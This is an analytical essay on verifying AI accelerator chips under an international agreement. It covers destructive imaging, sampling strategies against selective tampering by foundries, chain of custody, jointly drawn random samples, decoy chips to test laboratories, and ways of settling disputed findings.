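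Catching all six changes is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because one that catches only 61% of such changes would still catch all six about one time in twenty. The images and the first team's results had also been public for three years, so the second test was not blind in the way the first was. Puschner's team had chosen the substituted cells at random, whereas a real tamperer would look for changes that are hard to see.

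Both tests covered only the lowest layers of the chip and the cells there, so they provide little evidence about alterations to the wiring above. Dorschel and colleagues also leave out changes to how a foundry processes its wafers, which can affect a circuit's behavior without obviously changing its appearance. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult to apply to a whole chip.

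### From 28 nanometres to current accelerators

The 28-nanometre process is more than a decade old, and the leading accelerators come from processes several generations newer. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a blockchain research organisation, the state of the art is around 2 nanometres. Features on such a chip are larger than the name suggests, with gates about 45 nanometres apart and the finest wires about 20. Still, Flashbots thinks altered circuits become harder to detect as features shrink, because microscopes have limited precision.

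Dorschel and colleagues are optimistic that their method will work on newer processes as long as the vias remain clearly visible. But cells looked more alike on the 28-nanometre chip than on the three older ones, and the researchers expect this trend to continue. If they are right, better microscopes would raise sensitivity on newer chips, but visibility would keep falling.

A large chip would also produce far too many false alarms for analysts to check by hand. The Bochum software wrongly flagged about one cell in 3,000. An accelerator with 20 billion transistors, at an average of ten per cell, would have two billion cells. At the same error rate, the software would flag about 670,000 sound cells on every chip. Inspectors could concentrate on the governance circuitry, a small part of the chip, but they would then miss alterations elsewhere that affect it.

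Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a finished leading-edge chip. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Imaging the chip layer by layer could in theory recover the whole design, but they call its feasibility "unclear". They are confident only about chips with a single layer and much larger features.

They also object that testing dozens of chips cannot guarantee that the others are sound, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. This is true, but random sampling only needs a reasonable chance of drawing a tampered chip and recognising it. Their doubt about feasibility is more serious because it concerns whether a tampered chip would be recognised. As far as the literature here shows, nobody has published a test like the Bochum one on a current accelerator, so s and v for such a chip are unknown. The values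 of 0.5 and 0.7 above are only illustrations.

### What the images leave out

A chip can match its layout exactly and still be compromised, because some of its security depends on information that the layout doesn't contain. The most important example is the secret key that lets a chip prove its identity. Flashbots describes a common practice in which someone generates the key outside the chip and then writes it in. Whoever does this can keep a copy without leaving a trace on the chip. Anyone with the copy could make another device answer location checks as if it were the original chip.

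Another example is the authority to sign firmware, since whoever holds the signing key can replace the rules on a perfectly made chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats both problems as key management, separate from checking that hardware matches its design. It suggests that the parties would need a secure way to revoke signing keys.

The permanent settings written into each chip after fabrication can also be wrong. A layout shows where the chip stores a setting, but not what the value should be. If a setting turned off a licence check, for example, the circuits would still look correct. Inspectors would need a list of approved values and would have to read the settings from each sampled chip before taking it apart. They would still miss any changes made after the sample was drawn.

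*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that none gives sufficient protection by itself. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. For governance circuitry, this means combining imaging with controls on keys, firmware and settings, because a clean image provides no evidence about them.

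### False alarms

A flagged cell becomes a false alarm only if the analysts examine it and wrongly conclude that someone has tampered with the chip. If this happens in 1% of inspections of sound chips, 300 such inspections will produce three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The chance of at least one false alarm is calculated the same way as the chance of detecting tampering. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of untampered chips, an honest foundry would set off as many alarms as a foundry that had tampered with 1% of its chips and faced perfect inspectors, so inspectors couldn't tell the two apart by the number of alarms alone. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, inspectors would need an error rate of about one in 5,850 for 300 inspections, or about one in 19,500 for 1,000 inspections.

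Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would miss more tampering. Suppose a stricter standard cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and the sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.25. If 1% of the chips were tampered with, a 95% chance of detecting at least one of them would require 1,197 inspections instead of 598, even if the method were capable of detecting the alteration. The chance of at least one false alarm over those 1,197 inspections would be 11%.

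Inspectors can't take the same chip apart twice, but they can check a suspicious result by reviewing the saved images and looking at the same spot on other chips. Dust is unlikely to appear there twice, while an altered mask set would leave the same change on every chip printed from it. But if the tamperer altered only a few chips, the others would look sound, so a clean second chip doesn't prove that the first result was a false alarm. A false accusation could damage the agreement between the states involved, so inspectors would have to decide in advance how much confirmation they need.

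### Time and cost per chip

If all the chips are worth the same, destroying one in a thousand for inspection costs 0.1% of the shipment's value, whatever the price per chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, a shipment of one million chips is worth $30 billion and the 1,000 inspected chips are worth $30 million.

Laboratory costs are much less certain. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, say that methods such as X-ray scanning and destructive analysis take "days to weeks per device". Their paper is about microcontrollers, which are far simpler than accelerators.

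If "days to weeks" means three days to three weeks, 1,000 inspections would keep nine to 58 laboratory teams working without a break for a year. If a team and its equipment cost $2 million a year, which is a guess, the laboratory work would cost $16,000 to $115,000 per inspection. Including the destroyed chip, each inspection would cost roughly $46,000 to $145,000, or $46 million to $145 million for the sample. That is at most 0.5% of the value of the shipment.

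Full imaging of an accelerator could take much longer. If a chip measures 800 square millimetres, the inspectors need one pixel for every 5 nanometres, and their microscope records 20 million pixels a second, imaging one layer would take about 19 days. The upper layers are coarser and would go faster, but imaging a dozen or more layers could still take months. At the assumed rate, each extra month would add about $167,000 to the cost of inspecting one chip.

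Analysing the images should be less of an obstacle. Dorschel and colleagues needed roughly 25 hours for the 28-nanometre chip, excluding preparation and photography, and most of that was computing time on a laptop. An accelerator might need thousands of times more computing, but many machines can share the work, and inspectors can reuse the reference patterns for later chips with the same cell library.

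If buyers had to store a $30 billion shipment until the laboratories finished, interest at 5% a year would cost about $29 million a week, almost as much as the chips destroyed in the inspections. The lost use of the accelerators would probably cost more. Inspectors could avoid these costs by releasing the rest of the shipment right after drawing the sample, but any tampered chips would then be in use for weeks or months before the laboratories could report a problem.

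## Tampering with only some lots or some buyers' chips

A foundry that wants to weaken 5,000 accelerators could alter five whole lots, scatter the changes across a year's output, or send all the altered chips to one customer. This choice doesn't affect inspectors' chance of catching the tampering if they sample at random from the entire shipment, but it matters a lot if they open only a few crates to save effort or can reach only some of the deliveries.

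### How many chips a change reaches

If the foundry alters the mask set it uses for the whole shipment, inspecting one chip is enough, provided the method can detect the change. To alter fewer chips, the foundry could print chosen wafers from a second mask set or change how it processes chosen lots. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) states that nobody can add a hidden circuit to a chip after fabrication and packaging. Someone could still tamper with the keys and settings of individual chips at that point. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point about chip security in general, stating that adversaries cannot exploit every weakness at every stage.

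The illustrative lot of 1,000 working chips, or about 40 per wafer, assumes dies about as large as the Nvidia H100's. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives that die's area as 814 square millimetres. With smaller dies, a lot contains more chips. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a different kind of AI chip, estimates 115 dies of 520 square millimetres per wafer, 86 of them good at an optimistic yield of 75%. A lot with the same number of wafers would then contain about 2,150 working chips.

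### What it costs to be selective

A second mask set is expensive. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* puts the price at $2–3 million for the 28-nanometre process, and Liu and colleagues put it at around $30 million for a 5-nanometre process with 70 layers. According to Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*, AI chips moved from 4 to 3 nanometres between late 2025 and 2026, so a current set probably costs more.

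A $30 million expense adds $30 per chip when spread over a million chips. It adds $6,000 per chip over 5,000 chips, a fifth of the $30,000 accelerator price assumed earlier, and would double the cost of each chip over 1,000. Honest customers who need only a few chips have the same problem. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithography specialist Harry Levinson points out that because there are only 19 B-2 bombers, even the US military has to worry about the price of masks.

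The tamperer might not need a complete second set of masks. Liu and colleagues want to make sixteen versions of one chip, for unrelated reasons, and 60 of the 70 layers would be the same in all of them. By their estimates, the ten masks that differ would cost about $2.3 million per version, or $460 per chip for 5,000 chips. Masks for the finest layers cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones, so the price depends heavily on which layers have to change. It may also fall with time. An industry contributor to Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* recalls that 45-nanometre sets cost over $1 million when they were new and cost far less now, and expects the newest masks to follow.

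Ashok and colleagues expect a foundry to pay for separate masks whenever the gain exceeds the cost. A state that wants 5,000 accelerators outside the rules is seeking $150 million worth of chips, so the cost of even a full mask set would probably not deter it. A foundry can also change how it processes a few lots, which requires no new masks.

Tampering selectively also takes time. A leading-edge mask set typically takes two to three months to prepare, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), another AI chip proposal. Making 2-nanometre chips then typically takes 120 days, according to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). The tamperer therefore has to commit six or seven months before it has any altered chips.

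Tampering with only some chips also requires more people to know about it. Someone has to order the extra masks, someone has to send the right wafers to them, and if the altered chips are meant for a particular buyer, someone has to track them through testing and packaging. Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry can skip the tracking if the alteration will later take effect by itself wherever the chips end up. That suits a saboteur better than a state that needs the chips in its own data centres. Each additional person who knows could also report the tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, including for claims about chip production.

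The records are harder to judge because the foundry, which is the suspect, writes them. Foundries log test results for each wafer in a standard format and note how they sorted each chip, as *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry trade association SEMI, recommends going further, with digitally signed records that follow each device from raw wafer to finished product. If such records were honest, a lot that took an unusual route through the plant would stand out. But a signature shows only who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, so it can't show that the record was true to begin with. Inspectors would need copies as production happens, before anyone knows which lots they will ask about. Foundries guard this information closely, so Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral verification bodies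 and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data.

### Spreading the sample across lots

Suppose the foundry has altered every chip in five of the 1,000 lots, and the inspectors can inspect 300 chips. It is easiest to open ten lots and take 30 chips from each. But the chips in a lot are either all sound or all altered, so inspecting more than one per lot provides no new information. The inspectors have only about a 5% chance of detecting the tampering, because at least one of their ten lots must be among the five altered ones.

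Drawing the 300 chips at random from the whole shipment raises the chance to 78%. Taking one chip from each of 300 randomly chosen lots raises it to 83%. Drawing from the whole shipment does slightly worse because it sometimes picks more than one chip from the same lot, so it covers only about 259 lots on average.

The foundry can respond by spreading the same 5,000 alterations more thinly. The table shows the probability that 300 inspections detect the tampering if the foundry alters five whole lots, one wafer of 40 chips in each of 125 lots, or five chips in every lot.

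| How inspectors draw 300 chips | Five whole lots | One wafer in each of 125 lots | Five chips in every lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from each of ten lots | 5% | 61% | 78% |
| At random from the shipment | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| One from each of 300 lots | 83% | 78% | 78% |

Sampling by lot loses its advantage if the foundry alters individual wafers instead of whole lots. A foundry with a second mask set can do this by choosing which wafers to print with it. In a more extreme case, the tamperer alters only five chips in every lot, which it could do only by making changes chip by chip, such as to keys or settings.

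With 1,000 inspections, inspectors could take one chip from every lot. If the altered shares of the lots are f₁, f₂ and so on up to f₁₀₀₀, the detection probability is

P = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f₁₀₀₀)

If the foundry alters every chip in one lot, one of these factors is zero, so the inspectors are certain to catch the tampering if their inspections are perfect. A random draw of 1,000 chips would catch it only 63% of the time. For a given total number of altered chips, the product is largest when every lot has the same share, so the foundry does best by spreading its alterations evenly. Even then, the inspectors' chance of catching it is practically the same as with a random draw. If the foundry moves its 1,000 alterations from one lot to one wafer in each of 25 lots, the chance of detection falls from 100% to 64%.

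Inspectors should sample by lot where they can, since it is sometimes much better than a random draw and never noticeably worse. They should still pick the chip within each lot at random. They also need to know which lot each chip came from, so a foundry could remove the advantage by supplying false lot numbers, but it couldn't push the detection rate much below that of a random draw.

Thummala and colleagues note that laboratories already use some of their destructive tests on high-risk lots and on devices they suspect for other reasons. Inspectors could also target lots with odd production records, as long as these inspections are in addition to the general sample. If they replaced it, a foundry with tidy records would face no inspections.

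### When the altered chips go to one buyer

If all 5,000 altered chips go to a customer who buys 50,000, a tenth of that customer's delivery is altered. A 95% chance of detection would then require inspecting 29 chips from the delivery, compared with about 600 from the whole shipment. At the earlier rough estimate of $46,000 to $145,000 per chip, inspecting 29 chips would cost $1.3 million to $4.2 million, for a delivery worth $1.5 billion.

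A customer who fears sabotage might well pay for this inspection, but if the customer is the tamperer, an outside inspector has to do it. The inspector doesn't know which customer to suspect, so every delivery needs a sample. If 20 customers each buy 50,000 chips, 29 inspections per delivery come to 580, slightly fewer than the 600 for the whole shipment, so covering every buyer separately takes no extra inspections. If a state exempts one delivery, for instance because the chips are for its military, inspecting the other 19 more heavily cannot reveal tampering in the exempt one.

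*TPAD* (2015), a paper on protecting chips against hidden circuits, calculates how much of a batch testers must destroy for a 99% chance of finding an altered chip when 0.05% of the chips are altered. The answer is 8% for a batch of 100,000 and 58% for a batch of 10,000 (the exact formula gives about 9% and 60%). If inspectors tried to detect the same percentage of altered chips in every delivery, they would destroy most of the smaller ones. It makes more sense to set the same threshold for every customer, based on the smallest number of altered chips that would be useful. If a forbidden project needs 5,000 altered chips, half of a 10,000-chip delivery would have to be altered, and five inspections would be enough. Customers with fewer than 5,000 chips couldn't run the project alone, but several of them might be fronts for the same owner, so inspectors would have to group customers by who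 controls them.

### Assigning chips to customers at random

Aarne and Petrie's plan to give every customer a random mix of devices would make this kind of targeting much harder. Someone other than the foundry would decide, after production, which customer gets which chips. A customer who buys 5% of the chips would then get about 5% of the altered ones. The foundry would have to alter about 100,000 chips, a tenth of the shipment, for that customer to receive 5,000 altered ones. Randomly inspecting 29 chips, whichever customers they went to, would then probably find at least one that had been altered.

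The benefit depends on how much of the output the tamperer buys. The table assumes that the tamperer wants 500 altered chips and that inspectors examine 1,000 of the million chips in the shipment.

| Tamperer's share of purchases | Chips to alter, on average | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if it can choose its own chips | 500 | 39% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20% | 2,500 | 92% |
| 5% | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

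In the last row, 9,500 of the altered chips would go to other customers, any of whom might take one apart. But random assignment does much less against a state whose own companies and agencies buy half of what its foundry makes, and nothing if they buy everything. It is also weak protection when an attacker needs to get only one altered chip to the target. If the foundry altered 59 chips, a customer who bought 5% of the output would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one of them, and 1,000 inspections would have about a 6% chance of detecting the tampering.

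The proposal fits poorly with how companies buy accelerators. It works only for interchangeable chips, but customers order specific models with set amounts of memory. Some chips, such as Google's, have essentially one customer. Buyers who have reserved 3-nanometre chips won't accept 4-nanometre ones. Lapedus reports acute shortages of 3-nanometre capacity and too little advanced packaging, so sellers have no large stocks to shuffle. Export rules could divide customers further, because a chip that is legal to send to one country can be illegal to send to another.

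Sellers would have to hold chips back until they had enough to mix. A million accelerators a year is about 19 lots a week. Holding a chip for a week would cost only about $29 in interest, but customers waiting for scarce chips would object to the delay. The larger problem is that mixing works less well the larger the tamperer's share of that week's chips. A customer who takes 5% of the year's output in one large delivery could be taking nearly all of one week's chips, and would then receive nearly all the altered ones. Mixing a month's output would help more, but the delay would be four times as long.

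A cheaper version might randomise only within each model and each group of customers who may legally receive it. Inspectors would have to base the calculation on the tamperer's share of that smaller group. The registry would also have to record later transfers, or the tamperer could buy the altered chips from the customers who received them.

### Tampering that starts late

A foundry can leave its early lots alone and start tampering after they pass inspection. Aarne and Petrie want an initial batch made under the full set of oversight measures, to test those measures. This is sensible, but a foundry that knows which batch is the test has a strong incentive not to tamper with it.

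Mask replacement is another reason for inspectors to keep sampling. Unprotected masks for the finest layers gradually collect particles, and Chen's *Mask Contamination* cites industry figures of one particle per 10,000 to 20,000 wafers. The million-chip shipment takes 25,000 wafers. Over a few years of production, a foundry will probably have to clean or replace some masks, and finding no tampering in chips from the old masks is no evidence about the new ones. Inspectors would want to know about every replacement and to sample the first lots made after it.

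If inspectors keep sampling one chip in a thousand and the foundry alters about 357 chips a year, they have a 30% chance of catching it in any one year. The chance of detection rises to 51% after two years and 66% after three. After four years it is 76%, since the foundry's chance of escaping every year is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

The four years start when the tampering starts, so earlier years of clean results do not count towards them. A foundry that tampers only in the fourth year of inspections faces a 30% risk, the same as if inspections had begun that year. It would face no risk if inspections had stopped after year three. With the visibility of 0.7 used earlier, the 76% falls to 53%.

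Spending most of a fixed inspection budget at the beginning would be a poor way to deter tampering, because a foundry that tampers for its own benefit can choose when to do it and would choose the years with the fewest inspections. Inspectors may still want to spend the money early because mistakes are most likely when the design is new.

### Chips that never enter the registry

These probabilities apply only to chips in the registry. If a foundry makes five extra lots and never registers them, inspectors could destructively inspect every registered chip and find no tampering. The foundry wouldn't need to tamper with the unregistered chips, since it could leave out the governance circuitry altogether.

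Something similar seems to happen with cheaper chips. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a study in which Huang dissolved the casings of memory cards sold as the same Kingston product. Their insides varied widely, and he suspected some came from "ghost runs" (unrecorded production).

Five extra lots are 125 wafers. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) gives a price of $30,000 per 2-nanometre wafer, so the five lots would cost $3.75 million before packaging and memory. It also reports that TSMC expected to be able to process 30,000 such wafers a month by the end of 2025. The extra lots would be 0.4% of one month's production at that rate.

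To rule this out, monitors at the plant would have to account for every wafer and die. Making the million working chips in the illustrative shipment would also produce about 500,000 rejects. If 1% of those rejects actually worked, 5,000 usable chips could never appear in a sample. Aarne and Petrie therefore want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction. The monitors would also need to retest some rejects, because the foundry decides which dies have failed.

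Baker suggests that leading-edge plants report their stocks of AI chips and chip-making machines, and that inspectors look for undeclared machines. Inspectors might also watch the exits continuously and check what leaves. Aarne and Petrie add surprise visits to production lines and a register of the machines, so that inspectors notice if one moves to another plant.

There are few enough plants to make this plausible. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI and that only two or three plants probably support its 5-nanometre process. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest layers. The notes also recommend monitoring packaging, testing, server assembly and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Two or three companies make most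 of that memory, and monitors could use their sales to check the foundry's figures independently. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of memory, 5,000 unregistered accelerators would leave 40,000 stacks unaccounted for.

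## Drawing the sample and keeping it from being swapped

Even if every chip is in the registry, a foundry can defeat the inspection by replacing the altered chips in the sample before a laboratory opens them. It would need to replace only a few. If 1,000 of the million chips are altered and inspectors draw 1,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of detecting the tampering. That chance falls to 26% if the foundry can swap one altered chip unnoticed, and to 8% if it can swap two.

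Inspectors therefore need a chain of custody, meaning a documented and protected path for each sampled chip from selection to result. The table shows one complete procedure.

| Step | What a cheat gains if the step fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Record each finished chip's identity | The foundry can ship altered chips that no draw will reach |
| 2. Publish a commitment to the registry | The foundry can rewrite the list once it knows the draw |
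| 3. Draw the sample | Whoever controls the draw can steer it away from altered chips |
| 4. Seal and move the chips | The foundry can swap altered chips for sound ones |
| 5. Confirm each chip's identity | A substitute goes under the microscope |
| 6. Inspect | A lazy or bribed laboratory can pass chips it never opened |
| 7. Publish the results | Whoever holds the results can bury a finding |
| 8. Settle disputes | The foundry can dismiss a true finding, or a rival can make a false one stick |

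### Giving every chip an identity

Many chips already carry an electronic chip identifier, or ECID, a number that the foundry burns into one-time fuses while the die is still on the wafer. According to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, it typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Despite the post's title, nacicankaya only infers that TSMC uses ECIDs or something similar and keeps a record of them, and doesn't document either.

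The number stored in a chip's fuses is hard for an outsider to change, because nobody can restore a blown fuse without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit. But the foundry writes the numbers, so it could give an unaltered substitute the same number as an altered chip. A matching number is therefore weak proof that a chip is the right one, though it is still useful for finding the chip in the registry.

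A secret key inside the chip would be stronger evidence, as long as nobody has a copy. Flashbots suggests a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental manufacturing variations. Even the foundry can't make two alike, and attempts to read the circuit's fine structure should destroy the key. Inspectors would record the matching public key at registration. Later they would send the chip a random number to sign and check the signature against that public key. Flashbots would combine this with a second key that the chip generates itself, and wants teams to test open versions of both before anyone relies on them. The foundry makes these circuits too, so inspectors should examine them closely on the chips they open.

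### Fixing the list before the draw

The foundry has to finish the chips and finalize the registry before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could alter only chips outside the sample, or move altered chips to registry positions that were not drawn.

The foundry can commit to its registry without revealing it by using a cryptographic commitment. It runs the registry through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint, so anyone who sees the registry later can check that it hasn't changed.

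nacicankaya wants TSMC to do this for its production archive with a Merkle tree. The company would compute a fingerprint for each chip's entry, join the fingerprints in pairs, compute a fingerprint for each pair, and continue until only one was left. It would publish that last fingerprint, called the root, each time it added a batch. For a million chips this takes 20 rounds. To prove later that a particular chip was on the list, TSMC would reveal its entry and 20 other fingerprints, about 640 bytes in all, and could keep the other entries secret.

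The post is mainly about smuggling and secret data centres. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs to China. An employee who helped such smugglers could erase the missing chips from TSMC's database, but the altered database would no longer match the published root.

nacicankaya would let TSMC hide the size of each batch, but sampling would need slightly more disclosure. Inspectors must know how long the list is to draw from it. They would also need to see the whole list in confidence, to check that no identity appears twice.

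Like a signed production record, a commitment can't show that the list was true when it was made. nacicankaya considers this worry contrived, since someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is reasonable for past production. But under an agreement that restricted AI chips, a state would have a reason to make secret chips from the first day, so inspectors would still need the monitors at the plant.

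The foundry might also say that it has lost a chip the inspectors ask for, or has just shipped it. Baker suggests making facilities hold chips for a minimum period, as nuclear plants must do with certain materials, so that they cannot always claim a chip has just shipped. A missing chip should then count as a failed inspection, because excusing even one would help the foundry as much as one successful swap.

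### A draw that neither side controls

A foundry that chose the sample would leave out the altered chips. If the inspectors chose it, the foundry's government might suspect them of picking chips that an accomplice had altered to frame it. Both problems disappear if the two sides draw the sample together.

Suppose the registry numbers the chips from 0 to 999,999. One side picks 724,310 and the other picks 581,204. They add the two, get 1,305,514 and drop the million, so the first chip in the sample is number 305,514. If at least one side picks at random and neither knows the other's number before picking, every chip is equally likely to be chosen.

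Each side first publishes a fingerprint of its number, so that neither can wait to see the other's number before choosing its own. They reveal the numbers only after both fingerprints are public, and each checks that the other's number matches its fingerprint. A public formula would then turn the combined number into 1,000 selections. In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer than six digits, because a computer could quickly fingerprint all million possibilities and find the match.

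Whoever reveals their number last can work out the result before the other side does. If the foundry goes last and sees that the sample includes an altered chip, it can refuse to reveal its number and blame a computer fault. With 1,000 altered chips and 1,000 inspections, allowing one new draw after a refusal would cut the chance of detection from 63% to 40%, and allowing two would cut it to 25%.

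The agreement could treat a refusal as proof of tampering, but that would be harsh if a computer really had failed. A milder rule would let the inspectors draw 5,000 chips instead of 1,000 after a refusal. The second draw would catch the foundry 99.3% of the time, so the overall chance of detection would be 62.8%, almost what it was before. The 4,000 extra chips would cost $120 million at the assumed price of $30,000 each, and the side that refused could pay for them.

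The two sides could avoid refusals by using a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The US standards agency NIST has run one that publishes every minute. The two sides would agree to use, say, the first number that appears an hour after the foundry publishes the root. They would have to trust the operator, and China might not want to rely on an American agency. Some beacons split the work among several organisations so that no single one can predict or choose the number. The two sides could also mix the beacon's number with secrets of their own, which protects them from a dishonest operator but brings back the problem of refusals.

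Eastlake (2003), in *Publicly Verifiable Nomcom Random Selection*, proposed an open draw for a nominating committee at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

### Moving the chips under seal

Once the draw is public, the foundry knows which chips it would have to replace, so the inspectors should be at the warehouse, with the shipment under guard, before the draw is published.

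Proposals for checking nuclear warheads use a similar approach. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile site and pick a warhead at random. From then on, they and the host country guard it jointly, including on the way to the site where they will compare other warheads with it. Joint custody would be easier for chips because a thousand packaged accelerators would fit in a van.

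The journey to the laboratory is short, but by the earlier estimate, inspecting 1,000 chips would take nine to 58 team-years, so many would sit in storage for months. Nuclear inspectors use tamper-evident seals to show whether stored items have been disturbed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. The seals contain identifiers that are difficult to counterfeit, which makes it hard to break a seal and replace it with a copy. According to Baker, the agency checked 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020.

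Relying on seals alone would be risky when the suspect is a state. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, assume that a host country could defeat most existing seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. If they are right, sealed chips also need cameras and guards from both sides, and should preferably be stored in a country that neither side controls. Each side could also add its own seals, so a cheat would have to defeat two designs.

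### Tying the pictures to the chip

Before the laboratory starts, both sides should check the seals, read the chip's number and have the chip sign a random number with its key. They can't do this later, because the chip stops working once the laboratory strips off its upper layers. After that, only the custody record connects the remains with an entry in the registry.

Microscope images of an altered circuit don't show which chip they came from, so a dishonest laboratory could frame the manufacturer. Flashbots never found a satisfactory solution to this problem. It suggests using microscopes that cryptographically sign their images, and notes that an alteration is easier to attribute to the designer and foundry if only one of each has the layout. It says it has not looked closely at how hard an alteration would be to fake.

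The identifying fuses may help tie a chip's images to the registry. Flashbots mentions that blown fuses are relatively large, so inspectors could photograph them and read the chip's number from the picture. A forger could still combine that picture with pictures of another chip, but overlapping photographs taken in one continuous session, with both sides watching, would make that much harder.

### Testing the laboratories with decoys

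*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on a Flashbots forum, is the fullest public attempt to design a procedure for destructive inspection. The notes are undated but appear to be from 2024. The participants wanted assurance that would not depend on the manufacturer's honesty. They rejected letting buyers test their own spare chips, because a buyer who runs the hardware for other people might be colluding with the manufacturer.

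In one proposed outline, the manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public ledger, and a randomness beacon picks chips for analysis. Whistleblowers can nominate other chips if they put down a deposit. The laboratories post their results, and a second random draw distributes the remaining chips among the buyers. The manufacturer can also include deliberately altered chips as decoys among those it registers. It commits to a secret list of the decoys at the start and reveals the list after the laboratories have reported.

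Decoys catch a laboratory that saves money by reporting chips clean without opening them. If it skips half its chips, each decoy has a 50% chance of being opened, so the chance that it finds all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The table shows that the fewer chips the laboratory skips, the more decoys are needed to catch it, assuming it always recognises a decoy it opens.

| Share of chips skipped | Finds all of 10 decoys | Finds all of 30 decoys |
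|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |

Honest laboratories miss some alterations too. One that opens every chip and recognises 95% of decoys would find all ten only 60% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would often fail good laboratories. If the pass mark were eight out of ten, this laboratory would pass 99% of the time, and one that skips half its chips would pass about 5% of the time. A diligent laboratory that recognises only half the decoys would also pass about 5% of the time, which is acceptable because it too would miss half the tampering.

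If ten laboratories shared the 1,000 chips and each received ten decoys, the 100 extra inspections would cost roughly $4.6 million to $14.5 million, based on the earlier estimate. This seems cheap for the only direct evidence of whether the laboratories can detect alterations. But decoys measure performance only on the kinds of alteration someone thought to include.

Decoys are also poor protection against collusion. The manufacturer has to make them, so it knows which chips are decoys and could tell a friendly laboratory. According to the notes, involving the manufacturer in this way could also create new openings for attack. For example, a foundry might list as decoys some chips that it wants to use, so inspectors would have to recover and destroy every decoy not drawn.

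Inspectors could use the Bochum team's method and edit the layout instead of making altered chips. This would test whether a laboratory notices a mismatch, but not whether it photographed every chip, since old pictures of any sound chip would show the same mismatch. Checking the pictures for the chip's own number would partly solve this problem.

The participants "did not arrive at a protocol" for what should happen when a laboratory misses a decoy or flags a chip that is not on the decoy list. A pass mark would deal with missed decoys. If a flagged chip isn't a decoy, either it was tampered with or the laboratory raised a false alarm, and someone has to determine which.

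### When the foundry disputes a finding

To settle disputes of this kind, anti-doping officials divide an athlete's urine between two bottles, A and B, and seal both. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can ask for a test of B. Both bottles contain the same urine, so if the results differ, something went wrong with one of the bottles or tests.

Because a chip can't be divided into two samples, inspectors could set aside a second die from the same wafer for each chip they draw. They would have to seal it on the day of the draw, before anyone knew which chips would be in dispute, or the foundry could supply an untampered one. If the inspectors flagged the first chip, a different laboratory would open the second with both sides watching.

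The companion is weaker evidence than a B sample because it is a different chip. It should show any change that affected the whole wafer, but if the foundry altered five individual chips in a lot of 1,000, the companion of an altered chip has only about a 0.4% chance of being altered too. Finding the same alteration in the companion would be nearly conclusive, but a clean companion would only be evidence against tampering with the whole wafer. Even that result could be wrong, because the second laboratory might miss the change, though it would know where to look.

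Companions are fairly cheap. A thousand of them would tie up $30 million worth of accelerators, which costs $1.5 million a year in interest at 5%. The owner could sell the unopened ones once the results were final, but they would have lost value by then because buyers want the newest chips.

Inspectors could also preserve the disputed chip by comparing images of each layer with the layout before removing that layer. If they found something suspicious, they would stop, and the foundry's experts could examine the same spot with their own microscope. This would slow the work, and inspectors would often stop for dust and blemishes unless analysts ruled those out first. But it would give the foundry something close to a retest. The Flashbots participants had the related idea of carrying out the analysis in public, as officials do in some vote recounts.

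Each laboratory should publish a fingerprint of its results before it sees the decoy list or anyone else's findings, so that it can't revise its results later. The inspectors should then publish every result by a fixed date, clean or not, to make it difficult for a government to suppress an embarrassing finding through a private deal.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

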